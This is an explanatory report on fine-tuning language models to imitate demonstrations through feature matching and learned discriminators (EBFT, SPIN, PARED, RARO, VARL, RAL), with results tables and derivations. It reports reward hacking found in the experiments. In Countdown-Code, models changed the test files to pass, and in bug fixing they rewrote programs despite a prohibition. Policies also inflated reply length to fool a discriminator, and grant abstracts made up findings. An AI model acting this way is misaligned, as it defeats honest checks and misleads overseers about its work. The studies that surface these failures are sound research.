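| B | (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Rollout C gets the highest reward even though it is the least similar to the demonstration. The three rollouts average (0.67, 0.33), so the model falls further short on the second feature than on the first, and only C has the second feature. Without the diversity term, training would make C less likely.

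The baseline in the last column reduces noise. The usual baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts, but those rewards include diversity terms that depend on rollout j, which biases the gradient. Jelassi and colleagues therefore recompute the other rewards as if rollout j did not exist. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) analyze the uncorrected bias in models trained to sample from a stated distribution, using a reward of the same form with one feature per possible outcome. They prove that subtracting the plain group average pushes the model toward fewer outcomes and can move the optimum by up to 1/(n − 2) in total variation distance. This bound is 0.016 for their 64 rollouts and would be 0.5 for the four that EBFT uses.

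Their results also suggest that this kind of reward works when the features are exact. When asked to toss a coin that should come up heads 0.5 percent of the time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent before training and 4.1 percent after.

### Activations, whitening and eight-token rollouts

EBFT's feature map is a copy of the model frozen before training. It processes the prompt and the response, and the trainer takes its activations at the last token from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. The trainer rescales each layer's activations to length 1 and joins them into one vector. Jelassi and colleagues reason that early layers capture low-level information, middle layers carry meaning and structure, and the last layers mostly serve next-token prediction.

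Some directions in this vector are much larger than others and would dominate the loss. *Whitening* evens them out. For each prompt, the trainer computes the matrix

Σ = (1/n) × Σ_j φ_j φ_jᵀ

from the rollouts and multiplies every feature vector by its inverse square root. With only four rollouts and thousands of features, the matrix covers at most four directions, so a pseudo-inverse discards the rest.

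The paper proves that, after whitening, any two rollouts with different features have a dot product of zero, provided that the distinct feature vectors are linearly independent, as they almost always are here. For example, two rollouts with features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.8 before whitening and 0 after it. The diversity term therefore penalizes only duplicates, and two paraphrases of one answer count as no more alike than two unrelated answers.

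The demonstration also loses most of its length, because most of it lies outside those four directions. To keep the closeness term from becoming too weak, the researchers divide it by the lengths of the whitened vectors. They acknowledge that the resulting update doesn't minimize any particular loss. So the derivation above applies only to EBFT without whitening, though all the main results use whitening.

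The rollouts are only 8 tokens long for code and 4 for translation. The trainer cuts each training text at regular intervals and generates four continuations from every cut, using an attention mask to process all the cuts in parallel. With a cut every 8 tokens, a text of 1,024 tokens provides 127 prompts. Every rollout begins after real text, so the model never continues more than seven tokens of its own writing. This gives it little practice with compounding errors, which the developers cite as motivation for the method.

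The benefit extended to longer text. On coding questions, EBFT had a lower matching loss than SFT at every length tested. Jelassi and colleagues write in the paper that this advantage grows with length, but on their project page they write that it is larger near eight tokens.

### Coding and translation experiments

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B for code and Llama 3.2 1B for translation. The first dataset had 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. SFT trained on those solutions. RLVR sampled eight programs per question and rewarded those that passed all their unit tests. EBFT used the solutions but not the tests, and its loss included the SFT loss with a weight γ, set to 0, 0.03 or 0.1. Each method made two passes over the data, and in "warm start" runs the first pass was SFT.

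In the table, cross-entropy is the SFT loss on held-out demonstrations, and the matching loss is L_CFM without whitening. Greedy accuracy uses the model's most likely token at each step. Pass@16 is the share of problems solved by at least one of 16 samples. The accuracy columns appear to average scores on HumanEval and MBPP, which test Python, and MultiPL-E, which tests eight other programming languages.

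| | Cross-entropy | Matching loss | Greedy | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.338 | 0.361 | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.715 |
| SFT | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.483 | 0.455 | 0.728 |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.771 |
| EBFT, warm start | 0.190 | 0.255 | 0.534 | 0.508 | 0.756 |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 0.442 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.752 |
| RLVR, warm start | 0.389 | 0.402 | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.749 |

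EBFT was clearly better than SFT, which didn't raise greedy accuracy. EBFT's lead over RLVR was much smaller. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the best greedy scores without a warm start correspond to 81 problems solved for EBFT, 75 for SFT and 74 for RLVR. Matching RLVR is still notable, because EBFT's training didn't use information about whether a program worked.

Jelassi and colleagues interpret RLVR's high cross-entropy as damage to the model's language ability. Some of the high cross-entropy may be harmless, since a model that solves problems in its own way gives less probability to the reference solutions. They also ran RLVR without a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't establish that RLVR with a carefully chosen penalty would face the same trade-off.

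The second dataset was 40,000 samples of raw Python code with no questions or tests, so RLVR could not use it. EBFT had a greedy accuracy of 0.548 and a pass@1 of 0.524, compared with 0.504 and 0.467 for SFT. But the two methods had almost the same matching loss (0.320 and 0.321) and cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501), and in a wider set of runs, SFT had the lowest values of both. If EBFT improves accuracy by matching the expert's features more closely, its matching loss should have been clearly lower here too. Training on rollouts may mainly change which answer the model is most likely to give. That would be consistent with EBFT's smaller gain on pass@16, which was about 2 percentage points, compared with 6 on pass@1.

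For translation, the models trained on 100,000 sentence pairs. RLVR's reward was BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. The main measure was COMET, a learned score of translation quality.

| Greedy COMET | SFT | EBFT | EBFT, warm start | RLVR | RLVR, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT'22 (news and general text) | 0.747 | 0.740 | 0.753 | 0.704 | 0.738 |
| MTNT (Reddit comments) | 0.703 | 0.737 | 0.742 | 0.705 | 0.727 |
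| OpenSubtitles (film and TV dialogue) | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.684 | 0.708 |

EBFT's higher average came entirely from the Reddit comments, which are full of typos and slang, unlike the clean, formal training sentences. On subtitles, which were also outside the training distribution, EBFT and SFT tied. With a warm start, RLVR had the best average BLEU score (0.195, compared with 0.185 for EBFT), as one might expect of a model trained on BLEU.

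The paper is inconsistent about whether SFT improves cross-entropy on translation. SFT has lower cross-entropy than the untrained model in one table (1.782 against 1.870) but higher in another (2.692 against 2.567). EBFT has the lowest cross-entropy in both.

The out-of-distribution test for code measured greedy accuracy in other programming languages after training on Python questions. SFT lowered accuracy from 0.506 to 0.465, while EBFT raised it to 0.524 and RLVR raised it to 0.531. EBFT lost its advantage when it was warm-started with SFT. The SFT pass lowered accuracy to 0.440, and EBFT then raised it only to 0.476, still below the original 0.506.

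The researchers also compared individual outputs. In one problem, a program had to count how often a string occurs in a text, including overlaps. The SFT and RLVR programs skipped past each match and missed the overlaps, while the EBFT program moved forward one character at a time. In translation, RLVR often gave a reasonable French sentence and then added versions in other languages. EBFT's translations were cleaner but not always accurate. One that the paper labels clean turns "What a way for spring training to end" into a French phrase about happiness.

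### Do the features need to represent meaning?

Jelassi and colleagues describe EBFT's signal as semantic, meaning that it compares what texts mean instead of which tokens they contain. They tested several feature maps on the coding questions with γ set to zero. Results were much worse when they removed whitening or when they averaged the activations over all tokens instead of using the last one. Replacing the frozen network's weights with random numbers worsened results only modestly. A frozen network with 7 billion parameters worked about as well as the default with 1.5 billion.

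A network with random weights has learned nothing about code or language, but its activations still depend on which tokens it reads and in what order. If its features perform only slightly worse than trained ones, most of EBFT's advantage in this experiment didn't come from learned meaning. The damage from averaging can also be explained without reference to meaning. After a 500-token prompt, eight new tokens make up less than 2 percent of the average, so the averaged features are almost the same for every rollout.

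The result is less of a problem for moment matching itself, because random functions of a text are still features, and matching thousands of them constrains the model in many ways. But Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. A weighted sum of a trained network's activations seems far more likely to approximate helpfulness than a weighted sum of random features.

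These experiments may also be poorly suited to detecting the benefit of matching meaning. Over eight tokens of code, a rollout that resembles the reference solution in meaning will usually resemble it in wording too. Whole answers can share a meaning but differ in wording, since a physician could give the same advice in many ways. Comparing trained features, random features and simple word counts on long answers would be a much better test.

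The diversity term mattered even though whitening had reduced it to a penalty for duplicates. When the researchers halved or removed it and left out the SFT loss, cross-entropy rose during training. When they included the SFT loss with γ at 0.1, cross-entropy fell about as fast as with the full diversity term. The SFT loss can therefore partly replace the diversity term, since it penalizes a model for giving low probability to any demonstration.

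### Why would EBFT beat SFT at SFT's own loss?

EBFT achieved lower cross-entropy than SFT even without the SFT loss, at about 0.25 compared with 0.289. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, a blog post by Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), emphasizes that EBFT beats SFT on cross-entropy "despite not optimizing it," but its headline figure of 0.207 matches the run with γ at 0.1, which did include the SFT loss.

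Their explanation starts with an approximation. If the model's distribution π is close to the expert's distribution π_E, then

KL(π_E ‖ π) ≈ ½ Σ (π_E(y) − π(y))² / π(y)

The sum on the right is the *χ² divergence*. Suppose there are two possible responses. The expert gives them 60 and 40 percent of the time, and the model gives each 50 percent of the time. Both sides are then 0.020. The approximation fails when the model gives a response much less often than the expert does. If the expert gives a response 10 percent of the time and the model 1 percent, the KL divergence is 0.14 and the right-hand side is 0.41.

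Like an integral probability metric, the χ² divergence is a maximum over a class of functions. Restricting the class to weighted sums of the features gives

(μ_E − μ_π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_E − μ_π)

where Σ is now the exact matrix for the model. This is the whitened matching loss, so lowering it should roughly lower the KL divergence, which SFT also minimizes.

The argument explains why EBFT might reduce cross-entropy, but not why EBFT would do so more than SFT. The restricted maximum cannot exceed the full χ² divergence, so it can be small while the full divergence is large. EBFT also estimates Σ from four rollouts, ignores how Σ changes with the model, and rescales one term of the reward. The same argument applies to raw code, where EBFT had no real advantage in cross-entropy.

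With unlimited data and perfect optimization, no method could beat SFT on this measure, so EBFT's advantage must come from limited data or imperfect optimization. Rollouts may act as a regularizer by giving the model something new to learn from each time it sees a demonstration. The SFT baseline may also have been weak. The researchers tried two learning rates and two batch sizes for SFT, and both learning rates were at least five times EBFT's. A broader search that selected settings by cross-entropy would help separate these explanations.

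### Follow-ups and limits

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments as of early December 2026. The closest follow-up, *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026), is for diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining noisy text instead of adding one token at a time. It also matches features from a frozen network, but it keeps the features of every token and uses a Gaussian kernel. EBFT's loss matches only averages, so unlike the Gaussian kernel, it can't distinguish a feature that is always 0 from one that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half.

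Their ablation supports the diversity term, since removing it made models that work with discrete tokens worse and made models that work with continuous vectors collapse quickly. Models with 16 billion parameters that were trained with the term could generate more tokens in parallel with similar or higher accuracy on math and code. This extends feature matching to larger models, but the purpose was to generate text faster, not to help ordinary language models imitate better.

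Other developers can already try EBFT in the Axolotl toolkit, which added it in April 2026, according to *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework*. According to the toolkit's documentation, *EBFT Training*, the default mode generates whole responses and leaves whitening off, a substantial change from the published experiments. For short rollouts, the default baseline is the plain average of the other rewards. By a short derivation (not from either source), with four rollouts and no whitening, this baseline has the same average effect as weakening the diversity term by a third. The documentation includes no benchmark results.

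EBFT is much slower than SFT. One pass over the coding questions took about 36 hours, compared with half an hour for SFT on one GPU and 28 hours for RLVR on two, though the researchers call the EBFT implementation under-optimized. The gains held at larger sizes, with greedy HumanEval accuracy rising from 0.37 to 0.60 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.55 to 0.69 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Jelassi and colleagues did not test larger models, and they list longer rollouts as future work.

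Their evaluations also all relied on unit tests or reference translations. None measured which answers people preferred, or whether the trained models refuse harmful requests or exploit flaws in a judge. EBFT needs no checker during training, so it should be most useful for questions like the parent's about a feverish baby, but nobody has yet reported results on them.

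## What happens when a discriminator learns how the model differs from the expert?

Jelassi and colleagues fixed their features before training and compared the model's average features with the expert's. A discriminator can instead learn how the two differ during training, as in GAIL's work with simulated robots. In text, choosing a token is a discrete step, so the discriminator's gradient can't flow back through it to the model. SeqGAN, a 2017 method, avoided this problem by using the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning.

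### TextGAIL, SPIN and a fixed discriminator

*TextGAIL* (2020) adapted GAIL to text, using the response-level view. The discriminator D gives each response a single score, and the generator G and the discriminator play the game

min over G, max over D of E_human[D(x, y)] + E_G[1 − D(x, y)]

Apart from the constant 1, this is the discriminator's average score on human text minus its average score on generated text. If the discriminator D can be any function with values between 0 and 1, the maximum is therefore an integral probability metric (this report's observation, not the paper's). The generator gets only one score per response, which gives it little guidance. TextGAIL also trains it on human responses.

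*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which needs no separate discriminator. SPIN starts from an integral probability metric between the expert's responses and the current model's. It then replaces the plain difference in averages with a logistic loss, which keeps the function that separates them from growing without limit, and writes that function as

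f(x, y) = λ log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))

where π_old is the current model, π_new is the model in training and λ sets the scale. Fitting f therefore also produces the next policy, without reinforcement learning, and the next round uses fresh responses from that policy. If f could be any function, the lowest possible loss would be log 2 minus a Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence compares pairs that list the expert's response first with the same pairs in reverse order. Once the model matches the expert, the order makes no difference, and no function can beat a coin toss.

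In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator once to distinguish a model's responses after SFT from its responses before SFT. They then kept it fixed and used it to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model. A discriminator that compares an expert with a model can succeed just by recognizing who wrote the text, and comparing two versions of one model reduces that risk.

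A fixed discriminator can keep rewarding a change after the model matches the expert. Suppose a model is brief 40 percent of the time before SFT and 50 percent after. An ideal discriminator between the two models has log-odds of log(0.5/0.4) for a brief reply and log(0.5/0.6) for a long one. Using these as the reward for an exponential tilt of the SFT model, with β = 1, makes it brief 60 percent of the time. This is correct if the expert is brief 60 percent of the time, but it overshoots if SFT had already matched the expert at 50 percent. The reward extends whatever change SFT made, regardless of the expert's actual average.

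### PARED and its eight named features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal designed PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, so that a person can read the reward. PARED describes each response with eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Five are the proportions of topics that a statistical method finds from word frequencies, and the last is the length in tokens. The discriminator is

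D = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · u + b)))

where u contains the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. D estimates the probability that the expert wrote the response, and the policy earns log D, with a KL penalty.

This is still moment matching. Wiliński and colleagues show that zero weights are optimal for the discriminator exactly when the expert and the model have the same averages on all 44 terms. With the squares and products included, the comparison also covers how much each feature varies and how features occur together, which would have distinguished the expert from the mixture in the projection example.

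Despite the paper's title, the experts were language models. For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness. It wrote half the responses for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy learned to answer both. The researchers refitted the discriminators throughout training, with half the weight on the initial data and half on recent responses and their matching demonstrations.

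The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against the original model on 800 prompt-audience pairs, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ties don't count. "Direct scores" means maximizing the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| Direct scores | 72.4 | 68.4 |
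| PARED | 72.1 | 51.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SFT, then direct scores | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |

On Qwen, PARED improved the SFT model, while maximizing the scores directly made it worse. Wiliński and colleagues see this as support for using the demonstrations to learn how to weigh the features. On Gemma, however, maximizing the scores directly beat PARED by 14 percentage points after SFT and by 17 without it. PARED still improved Gemma's SFT model, winning 65.9 percent of direct comparisons with it, but most of the gain came from the child audience. Two models are too few to explain the reversal, and each result appears to come from a single training run.

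PARED looked better when demonstrations were scarce. With only 500, it reached 64.6 percent on Qwen without SFT, compared with 57.9 percent for SFT alone. On UltraFeedback, a general set of prompts with 4,000 demonstrations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED reached 71.7 percent without SFT and 66.6 percent after SFT, compared with 56.1 percent for SFT alone.

If PARED works by matching the expert's features, the distance between the model's features and the expert's should fall. The researchers measured this distance with MMD², using a kernel that can detect differences that don't show up in the 44 averages. Each entry gives the first and last measurement of a run. The topics and the kernel's scale vary between runs, so only the direction and rough size of each change are meaningful.

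| | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 0.0650 → 0.0199 | 0.0075 → 0.0236 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.0280 → 0.0062 | 0.0073 → 0.0112 |
| Gemma, HH-RLHF | 0.1543 → 0.1384 | 0.0047 → 0.0079 |

When training started from the original model, Qwen's features moved much closer to the expert's and Gemma's moved slightly closer. When it started from the SFT model, the distance grew in all three runs, including the one with PARED's best result, an 85.8 percent win rate. So closer matching, at least on this measure, can't explain that result. The researchers acknowledge that part of the measured gain may reflect the judge's preference for certain styles or lengths. In the run with the best result, the distance on length alone grew fivefold.

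### The length experiment

PARED's short feature list let the researchers trace one failure to a particular feature. They trained the Qwen SFT model twice on HH-RLHF, once with refitting and once with the first discriminator frozen. They measured length in units of 2,048 tokens. The frozen discriminator's weights on length were +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and its weights on squared length were +2.75 and +0.88. According to the adult weights on these two terms alone, lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds that the discriminator attributes it to the expert by almost 11. (This calculation is not in the paper, and it leaves out the products of length with other features.)

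The policy did lengthen its responses, from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. The frozen discriminator's AUC fell to 0.076. AUC is the probability that a random expert response scores higher than a random model response, so the model's responses outscored the expert's about 92 percent of the time. With refitting, the average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC stayed near 0.54, close to chance.

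| After SFT, against the original model | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| All eight features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

In direct comparisons with all eight features, the refitted policy won 84.2 percent of the time. A negative weight on squared length could have made the frozen score peak near the expert's average. But the SFT model's responses were initially about as long as the expert's, so the discriminator probably had little data on what distinguishes a response three times as long. Refitting supplies that data as soon as the model starts to write such responses.

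Dropping the length feature worked almost as well as refitting. For policies that started from the original model, it worked better, with a win rate of 84.6 percent compared with 72.1 percent when length was included. These two figures come from separate rounds of judging, however. The frozen discriminator also didn't cause runaway length in the run that started from the original model. The experiment therefore shows that refitting can stop this kind of exploitation, but not that every frozen discriminator fails or that length should be one of the features.

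### RARO compares the two answers side by side

PARED's features can't show whether a calculation is right. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a critic that reads complete answers. In its method, RARO, one language model is both the policy and the critic. The policy reasons and then answers a question. The critic receives the policy's answer and the expert's without labels, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the math experiments, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

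A short derivation, which is not in the paper, shows why these numbers matter. If the two answers are identical, guessing earns the critic 0.5 on average, so it should declare a tie. If they differ, it should choose one only when it has more than a 55 percent chance of being right. When it does choose, the policy averages less than 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an answer that matches the expert's. In a math problem, the expert's answer is the final result, such as y = x, so matches are easy to recognize. The critic sees the expert's answer but isn't told which of the two it is. This advantage would largely disappear for poems, which almost never match word for word.

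Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath has about 103,000 math problems, from which they used only the final answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judged the model's poems against them. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate against the published poems for the third, in percent.

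| | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | |

RARO came close to RLVR on Countdown but stayed about 9 points behind it on DeepMath. SFT was at a disadvantage because the demonstrations contained no reasoning, so it trained models to answer without reasoning first. On Countdown, RARO's policy learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack.

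The critic was also useful after training. When the 7B model wrote 16 answers to each math problem and its critic picked a winner through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from about 58 to 68 percent.

### Adding a verifier

Where a check exists, the discriminator can concentrate on everything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, call their method VARL and use the reward

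r = (1 if the response passes the check, otherwise 0) × D(φ(y), x)

where D is the probability that φ(y) came from a demonstration. Because the two parts are multiplied, an incorrect response earns nothing however human it looks. The discriminator can therefore train only on responses that pass.

They use D itself as the reward, instead of its logarithm, because it always lies between 0 and 1. For an ideal discriminator, its average over the model's passing responses is

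½ − ¼ × Σ (ρ − π)² / (ρ + π)

where ρ and π are the probabilities that the expert and the model give to each value of φ. The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero when the distributions match. In the medical example with four replies, a model that matches only the expert's feature averages gets an average reward of 0.46, compared with 0.50 for a perfect match. GAIL's reward for the reply that the model never gave was unlimited, but here it can't exceed 1.

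The first experiment used 22,000 buggy Python programs with human fixes. RLVR improved accuracy but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, even though the prompt forbade this. SFT made small changes that often failed to fix the bug. VARL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about the same as RLVR, while changing about as much code as the human programmers did.

In the second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote stories, and the check was whether a language model preferred its story to a human one. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 percent, as measured by a different, stronger judge. RLVR won slightly more often, but 30 percent of its stories were overwritten and over half had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of human stories.

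The third experiment used Countdown-Code, where the model submits a solution together with the test file that checks it, so it can cheat by changing the tests. The model trained with RLVR after SFT learned to do this. The gap between its pass rates on the tests it submitted and on the original tests was above 96 percentage points at all three KL penalty strengths that Damani and colleagues tried. With VARL, the gap was 1 point, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent. Cheating briefly became common around step 30 of VARL training, but then the discriminator apparently learned to recognize it.

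This result is better than distribution matching predicts. Because 10 percent of the demonstrations also cheated, the model should end up cheating about that often. Suppose it cheats in 96 percent of its passing responses. An ideal discriminator gives a cheating response a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.96) ≈ 0.09 and an honest one about 0.96, which strongly discourages cheating. If the model cheats in only 1 percent, the scores are about 0.91 for cheating and 0.48 for honesty, which should push it back toward 10 percent. (This calculation is not from the paper.) Perhaps this didn't happen because the discriminator's training data still included old responses from when cheating was common. The model may also have cheated too rarely by then to learn that cheating scored higher.

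### A judge as the only reward

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) again removes the verifier, and trains the judge as a separate model that can be much larger than the policy. In reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), the paper's method, the judge reads the question and one final answer, without the reasoning, and outputs A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to A. Unlike TextGAIL, RAL never trains the policy on the reference answers, so the policy has to develop its own reasoning.

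Three tasks had exact answers, which the researchers used only for evaluation. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, solving Countdown-Code puzzles, and working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text code for its structure.

| Accuracy | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
| SFT | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| RLVR | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
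| RAL, judge as large as the policy | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 87.8% (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched or beat RLVR, but it trained for longer. On the chemistry task, plain SFT was far better than either. RAL may have an advantage over RLVR on that task because RLVR learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong, whereas a judge can still score some wrong answers above others.

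The judge knows more than "reference samples alone" suggests, although the phrase is a better description of its training data. A larger judge has its own skills in arithmetic and chemistry. For Countdown-Code, the judge's instructions also include the rules of the puzzle, and its input states whether the model changed the test file. This may be one reason the researchers saw little cheating, although they point out that, unlike Damani and colleagues, they didn't begin by training the model on examples of cheating.

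The other two tasks had no exact answers. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter model had to write a research abstract. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the prompt didn't say so. When a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, provided the reward, 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge trained alongside the policy, almost all the abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed varied. The judges also differed in how they scored, since Haiku compared pairs and gave a yes-or-no reward, while RAL's judge scored single abstracts.

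In the second, a 32-billion-parameter policy wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants from their titles alone, with a 235-billion-parameter judge. Evaluators tried to tell the generated abstract from the real one. Five language models failed 35 percent of the time with RAL, compared with at most 4 percent for every alternative. Biomedical scientists and doctoral students failed 55 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But they had already failed 44 percent of the time before the policy was trained, and the rates for three frontier models were only 21 to 37 percent. RAL's advantage is therefore less clear with human readers than with language models.

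### Keeping the discriminator useful

A discriminator that can always distinguish the policy's responses from the expert's gives all the policy's responses nearly the same low reward. If the discriminator stops detecting exploits it had previously learned to penalize, the policy can return to them. The four methods address these problems differently.

| | Old responses in the discriminator's training | Pauses in its training | Other measures |
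|---|---|---|---|
| PARED | Initial data and the last 30 steps | None | KL penalty |
| RARO | Half from all earlier steps | None | Ties, one model for both roles |
| VARL | Half from all earlier steps | When its accuracy is above 80% | 20 steps of training before the policy starts |
| RAL | Some, in the grant experiment | When its average accuracy passes 75% or 90%, depending on the task | In the grant experiment, a slowly updated copy gives the rewards |

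Cai and colleagues tested how much each part of RARO contributes, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Without old responses, accuracy fell from 41.3 to 35.4 percent, about the same as SFT. After about 300 steps, the policy cycled through answers that temporarily fooled the critic, until the critic called everything a tie. The critic also always chose a tie when it couldn't reason before deciding, and accuracy was 35.9 percent. Judging one answer at a time gave 36.9 percent, and removing the tie option gave 38.6 percent.

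These measures don't make training completely stable. RARO's rewards oscillated on poetry, and RAL's success at fooling evaluators repeatedly dropped and recovered in the grant experiment. Damani and colleagues write that their engineering reduced instability but did not eliminate it. Wiliński and colleagues observed no instability, perhaps because a logistic regression on 44 terms is easy to refit from scratch.

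### What named features miss and free-form critics notice

PARED gives the same reward to any two replies with the same eight numbers. If a reply to the parent of the feverish baby gives the wrong dose of medicine, PARED can penalize it only if the error changes the scores from the model that rates helpfulness and harmlessness. A critic that reads the whole reply could detect the error directly, if it has enough medical knowledge. RAL's results fit this, since larger judges gave better rewards and small ones stopped helping or made the policy worse on Countdown-Code.

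A discriminator that reads the full text also picks up differences that don't matter. When VARL's discriminator read complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, so the policy's stories kept growing and shrinking and earned lower rewards. Damani and colleagues fixed this by giving it summaries of each story's plot, style and tone instead. Their discriminator is therefore a compromise between the two approaches, because a prompt describes the features and a language model extracts them.

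Even with named features, a discriminator can learn which model wrote a response rather than how good the response is. PARED's discriminators separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses with an AUC of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets and only the instructions differed, the AUC was 0.676. Some of the original separation may reflect which model wrote the text, though GPT-5.1 may also write better responses than GPT-OSS-20B even without special instructions. The highest-scoring of 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses beat a random one only 58.2 percent of the time.

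Developers can also find exploits more easily with PARED's kind of discriminator than with RARO's. PARED's weights pointed to length without anyone having to read the responses. RARO's critic writes out its reasons, but Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of criteria from them. The critic could also prefer very different answers at different stages of training.

The judge can miss some failures. RAL's grant abstracts increasingly cited preliminary findings, as real ones do, but the model was given only a title and made the findings up. The judge had no records to check them against, so plausible inventions earned the same reward as true results. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

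## Where does high-dimensional text break the guarantees?

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee wouldn't have prevented the invented findings in the grant abstracts. It covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the matched features, and it requires accurate feature averages for both the expert and the model. Both conditions are hard to meet with text. Even a model that matches every average exactly can do harm that the expert wouldn't.

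### Rewards that the features leave out

Write the true reward as

r = w · φ + δ

where δ is the part that the weighted sum of features doesn't capture. If w has length at most 1 and the model's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, then

J(π_E) − J(π) = w · (μ_E − μ(π)) + E_{π_E}[δ] − E_π[δ]

≤ ε + 2 max |δ|

because neither average of δ can be larger in size than max |δ|. Abbeel and Ng mention that performance degrades in proportion to the largest residual but don't give the constant. Syed and Schapire include the term 2 max |δ| / (1 − γ) in their theorem for discounted rewards. More demonstrations and more training reduce ε, but they don't affect the δ term.

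A constructed example shows that the gap can be this large. Suppose again that a reply has a reward of 1 if it is both helpful and brief, and 0 otherwise. The closest linear reward is 0.5 × helpful + 0.5 × brief − 0.25, which is off by 0.25 for all four kinds of reply. The constant doesn't affect the comparison because it adds the same amount to every policy's average. Half of the expert's replies are both helpful and brief, and half are neither. Half of the learner's replies are helpful and long, and half are unhelpful and brief. Both policies have feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5), but the expert's average reward is 0.5 and the learner's is 0, a gap of exactly 2 × 0.25.

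Most gaps will be smaller, since the loss is the difference between the expert's and the model's average δ. If a wrong dose lowers the reward by 1 point and no feature records doses, a model that gives wrong doses 10 percentage points more often than the expert loses 0.1 points. Training doesn't directly control that rate, so it depends on the starting model and on whatever else changes as the model matches the other features. Small residuals can also add up when rewards accumulate token by token. With γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.001 per token allows a gap of 0.2.

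### Too few averages for too many responses

To guarantee that only the expert's own distribution fits, whatever that distribution is, a trainer must match at least N − 1 features, where N is the number of possible responses. The N probabilities add up to 1, so N − 1 of them are free, and matching d averages imposes d linear equations. If d is less than N − 1, probability can be shifted between responses without changing any average, provided that the responses involved all have positive probability. For example, with the four kinds of medical reply and two features, the trainer can add the same small amount to the probabilities of "both" and "neither" and subtract it from each of the other two.

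Extreme experts are an exception. If the expert is always helpful and always brief, the averages are (1, 1), and only replies that are both helpful and brief can match them.

In the coding experiments with energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), the model wrote rollouts of eight tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 7 × 10⁴⁰ such strings, while EBFT compares a few thousand features. Jelassi and colleagues explain that matching features would recover the expert's distribution if the features were rich enough, and they hypothesize that theirs come close. But with so many possible strings, matching a few thousand averages can't recover every distribution exactly.

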